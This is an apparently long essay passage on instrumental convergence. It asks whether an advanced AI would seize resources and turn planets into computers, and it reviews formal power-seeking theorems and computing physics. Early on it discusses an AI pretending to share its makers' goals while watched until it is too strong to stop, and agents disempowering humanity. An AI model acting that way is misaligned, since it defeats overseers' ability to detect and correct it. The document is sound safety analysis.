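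Bostrom, quoted by IEET, answers the objection by saying that the AI may well understand what its makers meant and not care. If its final goal is the literal one, their intentions matter to it only as information it can use to pursue that goal. It might find out what they wanted so that it could pretend to want the same until it was too strong for them to stop. The possibility of pretence also weakens Yudkowsky's hope that mistakes in the laboratory would give a warning.

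This answer is correct about an agent that already has the literal goal, but it doesn't explain why developers would end up with such an agent. Critics have focused on this gap. IEET mentions Richard Loosemore, who argued that the problem assumes a style of AI development that nobody has to follow. *Varieties of Doom* claims that AIs will probably understand what people mean by the goals they set before the AIs become superintelligent. If so, developers can try to train a system to act on their intentions once it understands them and while it is still weak enough to correct.

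A reader of *Superintelligence 12* made a related point about the instruction to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. The reader argued that if the AI can't understand the part about leaving the world alone, there is no reason to think it can understand the part about making ten paperclips. This argument doesn't hold for a goal that programmers write in code, because a program that counts paperclips is far simpler than one that recognises whether the world is going on as usual. The argument is more persuasive for a system that learns what instructions mean from human language, since it would learn both parts in a similar way.

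Even then, developers need the system to aim at what they meant, and it could explain what they meant without aiming at it. They would mostly have to judge its aims from its behaviour, and a system that was only pretending to share their goal would behave well while it was being watched.

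## Whether usefulness leads to pursuit: formal models and their critics

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that more resources would help agents with nearly any goal, and that many such agents would therefore pursue them. Several researchers have since tried to prove this with mathematical models. Such a proof has to specify what the agent wants, what it can do and what else exists in its world, and most of the criticism has been about those details.

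### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares imagined a universe made of *n* separate regions. At each step the agent takes an action in every region, which may change that region's state. The agent has a pool of resources, such as energy, matter, tools or techniques, and it can take some actions only if it sets aside the right resources for them. Some actions use up resources and others produce new ones. Only resources pass between regions, so an action in one region can help the agent in another only by increasing the resources available there.

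The agent gives each region *i* a score, *U*ᵢ, that depends only on the region's state when the agent has finished. It chooses the plan that maximizes the total score, *U* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ. It is indifferent to a region if *U*ᵢ is the same whatever happens there.

A cheap lunch is a plan for one region that produces some new resource without permanently using up any of the resources put in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares gave the example of making solar panels, which takes a lot of energy at first but returns it later. Strictly, their definition requires every step to return everything the agent put in, so solar panels count only if a step is long enough for them to generate the energy used to make them.

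Suppose an agent wants as many telescopes as possible on a mountain, and region *i* is the valley below. With resources from everywhere except the valley, it can build at most 4 telescopes. With power from solar panels in the valley, it can build 6. Call the best score without the valley's resources *u* and the score with them *v*. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved three theorems about cases like this:

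- **Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to region *i*, and a cheap lunch there needs nothing that the agent's best plan uses elsewhere. Then at least one best plan takes resources from region *i*. In symbols, if *p* is a best plan that takes nothing from the region, and *p*′ is the same plan with the cheap lunch added, then *U*(*p*′) = *U*(*p*).
- **Theorem 2.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to region *i*, and a cheap lunch there supplies what the agent needs to score *v* elsewhere. If *v* > *u*, every best plan takes resources from region *i*.
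- **Theorem 3.** Suppose the agent does care about region *i*, and Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores it could give the region. If *v* > *u* + Δ, every best plan still takes resources from region *i*.

The proof of Theorem 2 is short. An agent that takes nothing from the valley can build at most *u* telescopes. The valley adds a fixed score *k* whatever happens there, so the agent's total is at most *u* + *k*. A plan with solar panels scores *v* + *k*, which is more, so a plan that takes nothing from the valley cannot be the best.

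Theorem 3 works the same way, except that the panels may lower the valley's score by at most Δ. If spoiling the valley is as bad for the agent as losing one telescope, the agent still builds the panels, because 6 > 4 + 1. If it is as bad as losing three telescopes, the theorem no longer applies, because 6 < 4 + 3.

In these theorems, an agent takes resources from a region if it performs at least one action there that produces a resource, so a single solar panel in a corner of the valley is enough. In their discussion, Benson-Tilsen and Soares went further and concluded that an agent would strip any region it had no preferences about whenever doing so left it with more resources. Deriving this from the theorems would require dividing the valley into small plots and treating each as a region. Theorem 2 would then apply to a plot only if the agent could score higher by using it than by using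 only the rest of the universe. This is close to Arbital's condition that some better plan always uses one more joule. The theorems therefore show that usefulness leads to pursuit, but extending them to whole planets and stars requires assuming that the next plot is always useful.

Taking a planet apart also fits the definition of a "cheap lunch" poorly. Overcoming the Earth's gravity would take about as much energy as the Sun gives out in a week. The agent would end up with more loose matter but less energy, and the theorems don't cover such a trade unless the matter eventually lets the agent recover the energy. Collectors around a star fit the definition much better because they produce energy, the same resource used to build them.

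### Three bits in each region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrated the model with a "Bit Universe" in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, which ruins the bit for good, or spend one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Each region has a weight, and the agent scores that many points for every 1 left in the region at the end.

A small case is enough to show how this works. Region *a* starts at 000 and has weight 3. Region *h*, where people live, starts at 110. The result depends on how much weight the agent gives to *h*:

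| Weight of *h* | Final state of *h* | Final state of *a* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All three bits burned | 111 | 9 |
| 1 | All three bits burned | 111 | 9 |
| 2 | Two 1s, one bit burned | Two 1s, one bit burned | 10 |
| 5 | 111 | One 1, two bits burned | 18 |

An agent that gives *h* no weight burns all of it and uses the three units of energy to fill *a* with 1s. If it left *h* alone, it would have to burn one bit of *a* to set another, and would score only 3. So *u* is 3 and *v* is 9, and Theorem 2 applies.

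The agent still burns all of *h* if *h* has a weight of 1. This scores 9, because each unit of energy from *h* lets the agent set a bit worth three times as much. If it instead kept the two 1s already in *h* and burned the remaining bit of *h* and one bit of *a*, it would score 8.

With a weight of 5, the agent burns two bits of *a* as fuel. It uses one unit of the energy to turn the last bit of *h* into a 1 and the other to set the remaining bit of *a*. The people in *h* keep their region, but the agent has altered it.

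Benson-Tilsen and Soares concluded that the agent doesn't leave *h* alone, whatever the agent's values are. In this example, that is true only because *h* initially contains a 0. If *h* started at 111 and had a weight of 5, the agent would leave it alone. An agent in the Bit Universe also only counts 1s, so it can't want a region to stay at 110. The general model allows such a goal, which is like wanting to keep a valley unchanged. If the agent gave *h* 15 points for staying at 110 and none for anything else, it would leave *h* alone and score 18 instead of 9.

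When the agent cares about *h*, what happens there also depends on what a 1 stands for. The agent's caring protects the region only if the agent likes roughly what is already there. If each 1 is a healthy forest, the agent plants a forest. If each 1 is a block of processors, it turns the whole region into computers.

### What the model leaves out

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that their model is simple, and several of its simplifications bear directly on planets and stars:

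- **Only final states count.** The agent doesn't mind how it reaches the final state or how long it takes. It can't object to stealing or breaking a promise, and it is infinitely patient.
- **The agent maximises exactly.** It always finds the best plan, however complicated, without having to search for it.
- **There are no rivals.** Nobody else makes plans, so no other agent can take a region first or defend it.
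- **Conflict costs nothing.** Burning a bit of *h* is as easy as burning a bit of *a*, because the people who live there don't resist. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argued that a powerful agent would trade with people only while trade gained it more than force. That follows for a maximiser, but the model contains no estimate of what force would cost.

The assumption of exact maximising matters most for computronium, because an agent that already knows its best plan has no use for computers to think with. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggested one way to add computing power to the model, which was to let the agent act only once every hundred turns until it acquires certain resources, but they called this kind of fix somewhat ad hoc. They also wrote that a future model of imperfect agents might reveal a desire for computing power, among other goals. If all its assumptions hold, the existing proof shows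 that an agent would take matter and energy, but not that it would turn them into processors.

### Counting shuffled rewards

Turner and colleagues took a different approach in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). The philosopher David Thorstad simplifies their argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. A reward function assigns a reward to every state.

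They wanted to show that most reward functions favour keeping options open. Because there are infinitely many reward functions, they had to define "most". For any list that gives each state a reward, they considered every way of rearranging the same rewards among the states. In their sense, most reward functions favour one choice over another if, for every starting list, at least as many of the rearrangements favour the first choice as favour the second.

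Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or walk through a door and settle permanently in one of three rooms. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the off state and the three rooms. Being off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 a patient robot does better by staying on. With a thousand rooms, staying on would be better in about 99.9 per cent of the assignments.

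Turner and colleagues proved two general results of this type. They defined an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the reward it can expect from there if it acts as well as possible, averaged over the reward functions it might have. First, if the possible futures from one state include a copy of those from another, the state with more futures gives at least as much power under most reward functions. Second, actions that lead to more futures are at least as likely to be the best ones, provided that the agent can't reach the same places by some other action.

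These results are about options, and Turner and colleagues only conjectured that patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. One could try to extend the counting argument to planets. An agent could put a kilogram of computronium into far more patterns than it could a kilogram of rock. If each pattern counts as a separate state, shuffling the rewards among states will nearly always put the highest one on a computronium pattern, so most reward functions will favour converting the rock.

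Thorstad raises an objection that also defeats this extension. Suppose engineers replace the robot's off state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the robot counts different numbers of sheep, for example. The robot can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either engineers could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

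If an agent doesn't care which pattern a block of computronium holds, the block's trillions of possible patterns give it only one option. This doesn't affect the argument that computers are useful for reaching other things.

Thorstad also doubts that shuffling can predict behaviour. Suppose someone can either help an old lady across the road or rob her, and values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping these values gives a person who prefers to rob her. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most of the shuffled versions favour some crime, but the real person is no more likely to commit one. This seems right, because the prediction depends on how likely an agent's training is to give it each set of values, which we can't learn by counting the possible sets.

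### Agents that want several things at once

Thorstad's more general argument concerns agents with several goals. He divides Bostrom's thesis into separate claims and adds a stronger one:

- **Goal Realization.** Some things would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed.
- **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and disastrously lose its power.

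Goal Realization is close to the claim that computation would be useful, and Goal Pursuit is close to the claim that agents would go after it. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about how far an agent would go, but it differs from the conversion claim because an agent could take over the Earth and build almost nothing, or dismantle a lifeless planet without hurting anyone.

Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Bostrom's definition covers whether something would help an agent reach a goal, but what the agent does depends on all its goals. Thorstad notes that most people want some money, few would do serious harm to get a great deal of it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world.

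This is a good objection to inferring pursuit from usefulness alone. It is also compatible with Theorem 3, in which Δ measures how much the agent cares about a region. If robbing the bank would gain Thorstad 50 points but the harm would lose him 500, he would not rob it. However, the theorem cannot represent an objection to robbery itself, because it scores only outcomes.

Having several goals restrains an agent much less in places that most of those goals aren't about. Suppose an agent cares a great deal about people's welfare and keeping its word, and very slightly about knowing more digits of pi. Near the Earth, its first two goals rule out almost everything that would hurt anyone. They rule out nothing around an empty star that it has made no promises about, and even a very slight interest in pi is a reason to build computers there. To leave the star alone, the agent would need a goal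 that concerns the star, a better use for the probes it would send, or an interest in pi that runs out.

Thorstad thinks an AI would have to be very badly misaligned to disempower humanity. It would have to give people's interests far too little weight, or value another goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighed those interests. He calls the second case rapid swamping. Swamping is easy to imagine if the agent adds up value across stars. An agent that valued everything on Earth at a billion points and each converted star at one point would still rate converting the galaxy's more than 100 billion stars above keeping the Earth, if it believed it had to choose.

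But Thorstad doubts that developers would build such an agent, because modern language models understand moral reasons. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research if its only aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible. The model refused and gave sensible reasons. This is good evidence that it knows what people would want, but weaker evidence of how a more capable system would behave while working on its own for years.

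One case Thorstad discusses suggests how usefulness could lead to pursuit without perfect reasoning. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in places with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Keys had been useful for so long that the agent pursued them for their own sake. An AI trained on many tasks where more computing power helped might similarly come to want computing power. Thorstad replies that the key collector was a very simple system, and that more capable ones trained in a much wider range of situations should make fewer such mistakes.

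### Desires drawn at random

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), also objects to the step from usefulness to pursuit. He writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and would probably fail. Some reply that a superintelligence could get resources with much smaller downsides. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the superintelligence's desires.

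That answer is only partly right. An agent with almost any goal gives up less time, and so less of whatever else it could have done, if it can collect a given amount of energy in a year instead of a thousand years. But it would still have to want the energy more than what it gave up.

Gallow then tests the thesis on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires nobody has designed. He represents ignorance about those desires by giving every possible history of the world a random score. The scores are independent of one another and symmetrically distributed around the same average. Under these assumptions, Sia is as likely to prefer dismantling Jupiter to dancing the Macarena as the reverse, and the same is true of any other two plans.

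When Sia has more than two options, or makes several choices in a row, Gallow finds that she is biased in three ways:

- She leans towards options that leave less to chance. Gallow doubts that this favours resources or a better mind, because the results of improving oneself are hard to predict.
- She leans towards options that offer more choices later. Suppose 100 prizes appear, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. Her favourite is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that she waits on the first day is 99 per cent.
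- She tends to keep her present desires. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), dispute the related claim that rational agents must preserve their goals.

The bias towards more choices looks the most like a reason to gather matter, since an agent that owns a planet can do more with it later. Gallow warns that it isn't a bias towards safety, or towards power in the ordinary sense. If Sia could either stop or play a round of Russian roulette, and got another choice if she survived, the bias would favour playing. The biases can also be slight: in one of his examples, the probabilities that Sia chooses each of three options are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

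A reader of Gallow's draft objected that his models contain no actions like gathering resources or improving technology, so they couldn't have shown a bias towards such actions. The reader proposed a world of a thousand numbers, which the agent can edit for a million steps. An ordinary edit changes a number by 0.01, but if the agent spends its first step improving its technology, every later edit can change a number by 0.1. The reader argued that any two particular plans might be equally likely to beat each other, while almost all the best plans would begin by improving technology.

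Gallow replied that he didn't know what would happen in such a world. Actions that lead to more choices are favoured because they open up more plans, but those plans may be less predictable, which counts against the actions. The reader answered that one could make the world fully predictable and keep the number of choices the same, so that neither bias applied.

Who is right depends on whether similar outcomes get similar scores, a question that gets little attention in the exchange. Suppose a traveller can walk to 100 places in her own village or drive to 100 places across a continent, and wants to reach the best one. If every place gets its own unrelated score, as in Gallow's model, the best place is as likely to be in the village as outside it, so the car gives her no advantage. If the places in the village are nearly the same while the distant ones differ, the village in effect offers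 one option against 100, and the best place is a distant one about 99 times in 100.

Under nearly every goal that people discuss, similar worlds have similar value. A paperclip maximiser, for example, values a world with a trillion paperclips almost the same as a world with a trillion and one. Tools that let an agent change the world more are valuable to most agents with goals like this. This supports the view that a typical agent would want matter, energy and better technology if getting them took only one step in a million. It gives less support to the view that the agent would convert planets and stars on a vast scale, because each star takes more steps, which the agent might prefer to spend on something else.

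### Power and near-absolute power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to find what is true in the thesis without assuming as much about the agent's world. The paper considers an expected-utility maximiser with a random utility function, and measures its power by the range of outcomes it can bring about and how reliably it can do so. One option gives the agent more power than another if it allows everything the other does and something more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the option that gives more power, and will almost certainly choose it if it extends what the agent can do in every direction. The agent will also accept some risk to gain power. Suppose its expected utility is 0.90 now and would be 0.95 with more power, and failure would leave it with zero. It should try if the chance of failure is below about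 5 per cent.

Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might extend an agent's abilities in every direction, but admits that this requires quite a bit of idealisation. Real choices usually involve giving something up. An agent that turns the Moon into processors gains computing power but gives up whatever it could have done with the Moon intact, so neither converting the Moon nor leaving it alone allows everything the other does.

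One might hope to rank such options anyway, with a general measure of power. Tarsney proves that no measure can rank every pair of options and still predict what a random agent is likely to choose. His proof uses a pair of options that can be illustrated with ten possible outcomes:

- **Protection.** The agent rules out one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely.
- **Reach.** The agent makes one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which gives it a probability of 3/12.

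An agent that is happy with every outcome except one scores 1 with protection and 11/12 with reach, while an agent that wants only one outcome scores 1/9 with protection and 3/12 with reach. Which option gives more power therefore depends on what the agent wants. An agent that mainly fears one disaster may want telescopes and defences. One that wants something very rare may need to search an enormous number of possibilities, which is a better reason to build computers.

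The exception is an agent that could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser can do better than that, whatever it wants, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts much more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about AI systems that live among many others of similar strength, as people do. For those systems, seeking power would be risky and would rule out things like a quiet life. Even an agent that could get near-absolute power might turn it down if its prospects were already excellent.

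This bears mostly on a singleton, or on an agent that could become one. Such an agent would have good reason to want control of the Solar System, and perhaps of nearby stars, even if it had no use for computronium. Its control might not always come at others' expense. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. But if one agent burns a star's hydrogen, another agent can't use it.

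An agent could also gain control of Jupiter and leave it in orbit. Building processors out of the planet would remove some of the choices the agent had before. Most agents may want the power to make that decision, but what they choose would depend on their goals and on how much more computing they need.

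## How much computation is worth its cost in matter

An agent that wants computation only as a means to other goals should keep turning matter into processors until the next tonne, and the energy to run it, would be at least as useful for something else. Omohundro's resource balance principle applies the same rule to resources in general. The size of the computer depends mostly on how quickly extra computing becomes less useful.

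### When another processor stops paying

The chess robot with 100 tonnes of matter did best with about 23 tonnes of processors and the rest in chess tables. If it had the Earth's mass, it would do best with about 245 billion tonnes of processors, which would fit into a cube of silicon less than five kilometres on a side. Nearly all the rest of the planet would become tables.

The robot needs so little because its winning rate levels off near 100 per cent. A manufacturer might benefit from thinking for longer. Suppose an agent's output is the mass of its factories multiplied by their productivity, and it has the Earth's mass to divide between factories and processors:

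| How extra computing raises productivity | Best share for processors | Mass of processors |
|---|---|---|
| It levels off, as for the chess robot | One part in 24 billion | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ kg |
| Each tenfold increase adds the same amount, starting from zero at one kilogram | 1.9 per cent | 1.1 × 10²³ kg, about one and a half Moons |
| Each doubling adds 10 per cent | 12 per cent | 7 × 10²³ kg, a little more than Mars |

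In the last case, the share stays the same however much matter the agent has. If productivity is proportional to *c*^*a*, where *c* is the mass of processors, the best share is *a*/(1 + *a*). None of these agents would turn most of the Earth into a computer, but two of them would build computing machinery with more mass than the Moon.

If an agent can melt down its processors later and reuse the matter, building them first mainly delays its other uses of that matter. An agent with no other use for the matter, such as one that wants only a proof, loses nothing by turning more of it into processors, so it keeps building until some other drawback stops it.

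Any of these agents should look for better processors before it looks for more matter. The laptops that Lloyd used for comparison in 2000 performed about 10¹⁰ operations a second, so an Earth's mass of them would perform about 6 × 10³⁴. He estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10⁴⁰ if nearly every atomic nucleus stored a bit, which is more than 100,000 times as many as the Earth's mass of laptops. But that kilogram would have to erase almost no bits. If it erased one per operation at room temperature, it would give off about 170 times as much power as the sunlight reaching the Earth.

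Improvements in computer design eventually reach physical limits. Vinding (2017), in *The future of growth*, cites Lloyd's estimate that computers would reach those limits within 250 years if their power kept doubling every two years, though Lloyd thought such sustained doubling highly unlikely. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman estimate that it could last no more than 600 years, even for a civilisation that expands at the speed of light. After that, an agent needs more matter to increase its computing power, and acquiring it is slow. A civilisation that had filled a sphere 1,000 light-years in radius would need at least another 260 years to double its volume.

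### Problems that repay more computing

Extra computing always helps in a search for good designs, but usually less and less. Suppose an agent generates random designs for a solar cell, and their quality follows a bell curve. The best of a million designs will typically be about 4.9 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a trillion about 7.1. A million times as much computing therefore increases the best design's lead over the average by less than half.

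Simulation can gain more from extra computing. Halving the grid spacing in a three-dimensional simulation takes eight times as many cells and usually twice as many time steps, so it needs 16 times the computing. With many standard methods, this cuts the error to a quarter. The agent can keep halving the spacing until errors in its starting data matter more than errors in the calculation.

Code-breaking can use any amount of computing, because each doubling lets an attacker test keys one bit longer in the same time. But the defender can add a bit to the key with almost no extra computation. An attacker who tried every 256-bit key, erasing one bit per key at the present temperature of deep space, would use up the mass-energy of about 17 million Suns. A quantum computer would need only about 2¹²⁸ steps, but the defender could respond by doubling the length of the key. A planet of processors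 would therefore be worth building for code-breaking only if the target had chosen keys that were too short.

Other problems stop repaying computation early:

- **Games already won.** In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides in checkers leads to a draw. No computer can improve on that. Likewise, an agent that already wins 9,999 contests out of 10,000 can gain at most one more.
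- **Chaotic prediction.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, predicting a month further ahead takes measurements about 30,000 times more precise, and predicting a year further takes about 10⁵⁵ times more. Extra processors don't provide those measurements. The agent would do better to build things that work in any weather.
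- **Questions that need experiments.** Suppose a project takes nine years of thinking and one year of laboratory work. Thinking 100 times faster cuts the total to about 13 months, and no further increase can bring it below a year. More laboratories might.

Chaos is a problem for the claim, made in the reply to critics of *Prediction* (the post about the squiggle maximiser), that more computing can always improve predictions of the future. Computing can still help an agent choose better experiments or replace some of them with simulations. This raises the amount of computing that is enough for the agent, but doesn't make it unlimited.

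### Unknown rivals and mostly factories

The post's stronger argument is that more thinking could always be worthwhile, because there might be an undetected rival or an unimagined technology, such as a way around the speed of light. One commenter thought that an agent with a simple goal would soon know everything relevant to that goal. He or she expected the agent to turn most of the Earth into a giant factory instead of a computer, which would be no better for people.

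Both could be right. Suppose the agent thinks that each tenfold increase in computing has a 1 in 100 chance of finding an invention that doubles its output. Each increase is then worth 1 per cent of output. Raising the share of matter in processors from 0.1 to 1 per cent takes 0.9 per cent away from the factories, so the agent does it. Raising it from 1 to 10 per cent would take 9 per cent, so the agent stops at 1 per cent. It has built mostly factories, as the commenter expected, but its processors weigh about four-fifths as much as the Moon.

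The agent would have to put the chance of finding something at more than 1 in 10 to take the next step. Each time it adds computation and finds nothing, it should also become less hopeful about the next increase. The possibility of a rival is an even weaker reason to build only processors, since the agent could use the same matter for telescopes to find the rival or weapons to resist it.

### Taking a planet or a star apart

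One can calculate the energy needed to pull a body apart against its own gravity by imagining it stripped layer by layer, with each layer carried far away, as lecture notes from the University of Maryland describe. For a uniform ball of mass *M* and radius *R*, the total is 3*GM*²/5*R*, where *G* is the gravitational constant. For the Earth this gives 2.2 × 10³² joules, which Scientific American rounds to 2 × 10³² joules, or a sixtieth of what the Sun radiates in a year. The Earth's dense core raises the true value slightly, so the total is about a week of the Sun's output.

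The formula for a uniform ball puts the energy needed to pull the Sun apart at 19 million years of the Sun's output. The Sun's mass is much more concentrated towards its centre, and a realistic profile gives nearly 60 million years. The heat already inside the Sun would supply about half of that, leaving roughly 30 million. As a check, OpenStax's *Sources of Sunshine* describes the nineteenth-century proposal by Lord Kelvin and Hermann von Helmholtz that gravitational contraction heats the Sun. Pulling the Sun apart reverses such a contraction, which could have kept the Sun shining at its present rate for tens of millions of years.

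| Body | Energy to remove an average kilogram | Time the Sun takes to radiate the total |
|---|---|---|
| Ceres, the largest asteroid | 0.08 megajoules | 0.2 seconds |
| Moon | 1.7 megajoules | 5 minutes |
| Mercury | 5.4 megajoules | 78 minutes |
| Earth | 38 megajoules | 7 days |
| Sun, before counting its own heat | 350,000 megajoules | Nearly 60 million years |

These figures leave out all losses, but they are small compared with the energy needed to run the processors afterwards. A kilogram of processor that drew as much power as a kilogram of human brain would use 38 megajoules in a month. In about 800 years it would use as much energy as it takes to remove an average kilogram from the Sun. So the energy needed for dismantling gives an agent that plans to compute for a million years little reason to stop at the Earth, or even at the Sun.

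Getting that much power quickly is harder. Taking the Earth apart using only the sunlight it receives would take about 40 million years. An agent that wanted to finish sooner would first need collectors around the Sun, and by then it would already be mining asteroids or Mercury, which takes a fraction of the energy per kilogram. This is a reason to take the Earth apart last, but the agent could still have uses for its matter by then.

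### Delays between distant parts

Light takes 43 milliseconds to cross the Earth, during which a present-day processor completes more than 100 million cycles. It takes about 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit. Processors that far apart can share a problem efficiently only if it splits into parts that need little contact, such as testing different keys. They are almost useless for a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

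An agent that must respond to something within a second can consult only machines within 150,000 kilometres, because a signal has to travel there and back. More distant matter can help it plan but not react. Signal delay also limits a small computer if it is fast enough. Lloyd calculated that in a one-litre machine at the physical limits, a signal would take about 10¹⁰ times as long to cross the machine as a bit would take to flip.

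Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, consider a civilisation spread across a supercluster of galaxies, which a message would take 326 million years to cross. The delay would hardly matter if the civilisation wanted many separate happy lives, but if it had to update its whole state before each step, the speed of its messages would limit how fast it could think.

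### Parts that turn against the whole

The commenter who expected mostly factories also argued that more computronium means a greater chance that some part of it malfunctions and revolts, so beyond some point, adding more would endanger the agent that built it. The reply was that the agent could double-check everything and build spare capacity, which would require even more computronium.

The reply works for random faults. If three machines vote on every answer and each is wrong one time in a million, two of them will be wrong together about three times in a trillion. Voting helps much less when all three share a design flaw, and it doesn't help at all when they are copies of one mind that decide to disobey for the same reasons.

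The agent could avoid much of this risk by building machines too simple to have goals of their own. But a machine that runs a star system for years without instructions needs judgement, and news of a rebellion at even the nearest star would take about four years to reach its owner. Bostrom points out that a singleton might refuse technologies that threaten its stability, and the same reasoning applies to expansion. An agent that wanted only a little more computing might reasonably decide that a distant colony wasn't worth the danger.

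### A limit on speed and a cost of erasing

Lloyd's limit on speed comes from quantum mechanics. To carry out a logical operation, a physical system has to change from one state to a clearly different one, like a switch going from off to on. A system with little energy can only change slowly. With average energy *E* it needs at least πħ/2*E* seconds, where ħ is about 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds, so a computer can carry out at most 2*E*/πħ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more parts doesn't raise the total, because each part then works more slowly.

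By Einstein's *E* = *mc*², a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would have to become a plasma at around 600 million degrees to use all that energy. Even if it made only one mistake in 10¹⁰ operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

Erasing a bit usually produces heat because the laws of physics never turn two different starting states into the same final state. When a machine resets a bit to 0, it can't destroy the record of whether the bit was 0 or 1, so that information has to go somewhere else, usually into the random motion of molecules. A computer can avoid most erasing by saving every intermediate result, copying out the answer and then running the calculation backwards to clear its memory. It still has to erase errors, and it needs blank memory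 to write on.

These two limits call for different strategies. Lloyd's limit is on operations per second, so an agent constrained by it permanently loses any capacity it leaves unused. If it has a deadline, it should start turning planets into computers at once. An agent short of fuel can save it for later, so it should prevent waste and avoid using fuel on anything trivial.

Preventing stars from wasting matter may not be urgent. Sandberg and colleagues calculated that a typical star radiates less than a thousandth of its mass over its lifetime. An agent able to convert mass completely into energy would lose little by letting stars burn. An agent that depended on fusion would lose much more, since the Sun will use up roughly a tenth of its hydrogen while it shines as it does now.

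### Whether to wait for a colder universe

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, and the background radiation that fills space cools as the universe expands. It is now at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. After about 1.4 trillion years it will reach its lowest temperature, roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, where a joule will be enough to erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as today. Sandberg and colleagues therefore argued that a civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible should gather resources early and then wait. They called the wait aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation, and offered it as a reason why nobody has seen any aliens.

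If this were right, an agent that wanted a large but limited amount of computing could wait instead of taking more matter. On their figures, the mass-energy of the Earth alone would eventually power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would now. They noted, however, that waiting might be risky if the agent had expansionist neighbours.

They expected the practical gain to be smaller. After about 270 billion years, errors from quantum effects would outnumber those from heat, and a civilisation might start computing then, gaining a factor of about 270 million. It would also have to work slowly, because its own waste heat would warm it. Using energy 10,000 times more slowly would make it ten times colder, so the same fuel would support ten times as much computing. An impatient civilisation could pause its minds so that nobody experienced the delay, but it would need enough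 coordination to keep any faction from waking early. It would also leave machines to guard against latecomers.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that the aestivation argument assumes the heat from erasing bits must go into the background radiation, when a civilisation can put it somewhere else. Erasing a bit uses up negentropy, a measure of how far a system is from its most disordered possible state. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature.

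Suppose two tubs each hold 100 litres of water, one at 77 °C and the other at 7 °C. An ideal engine running between them could power the erasure of about 5 × 10²⁶ bits. The disorder from the erased bits would end up in the water, and both tubs would settle at 42 °C. The number of bits doesn't depend on the temperature of space, so waiting a trillion years for space to cool would not allow more erasure. The present universe is full of hot stars and cold rocks that an agent could use in the same way.

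Waiting helps a civilisation compute more only once everything it can reach has settled at one temperature and only the sky is colder. Halving the temperature of the sky would then roughly double the number of bits it could erase. Bennett and colleagues argued that even then the civilisation could avoid waiting for a time. It could build a large insulated box containing only background radiation, dump its waste heat into the box, and build another when that one warmed up. It would have to wait only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach.

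This is a convincing reply to the case for waiting, although Bennett and colleagues doubted that their simple model of the background radiation captures the real far future. The reply also strengthens the case for expansion, because even lukewarm, inert matter would be useful for building boxes. But it is an argument for controlling matter, most of which would become insulation rather than computers.

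Friction, which Sandberg and colleagues left out, is a reason to build more processors. Bennett and colleagues pointed out that the energy each operation loses to friction is proportional to the machine's speed. Two processors at half speed do the same work as one at full speed and lose half as much energy to friction. An agent with plenty of matter and little free energy should therefore build more processors than its problems seem to need and run them slowly.

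Running more slowly saves energy only up to a point, because errors keep appearing however slowly the machine runs. If each operation takes time *t* and loses energy *a*/*t* to friction and *bt* to errors, the total loss is lowest when *t* = √(*a*/*b*). Suppose the best pace is one operation a second, each processing element contains 1,000 carbon atoms, and the agent needs 10³⁰ operations a second, enough on Bostrom's figures for ten trillion human brains. It would want about 20,000 tonnes of processors. Even if the best pace were one operation a year, it would want about 600 billion tonnes, a ten-billionth of the Earth's mass.

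## Whether the Earth would be spared, and whether rivals would allow it

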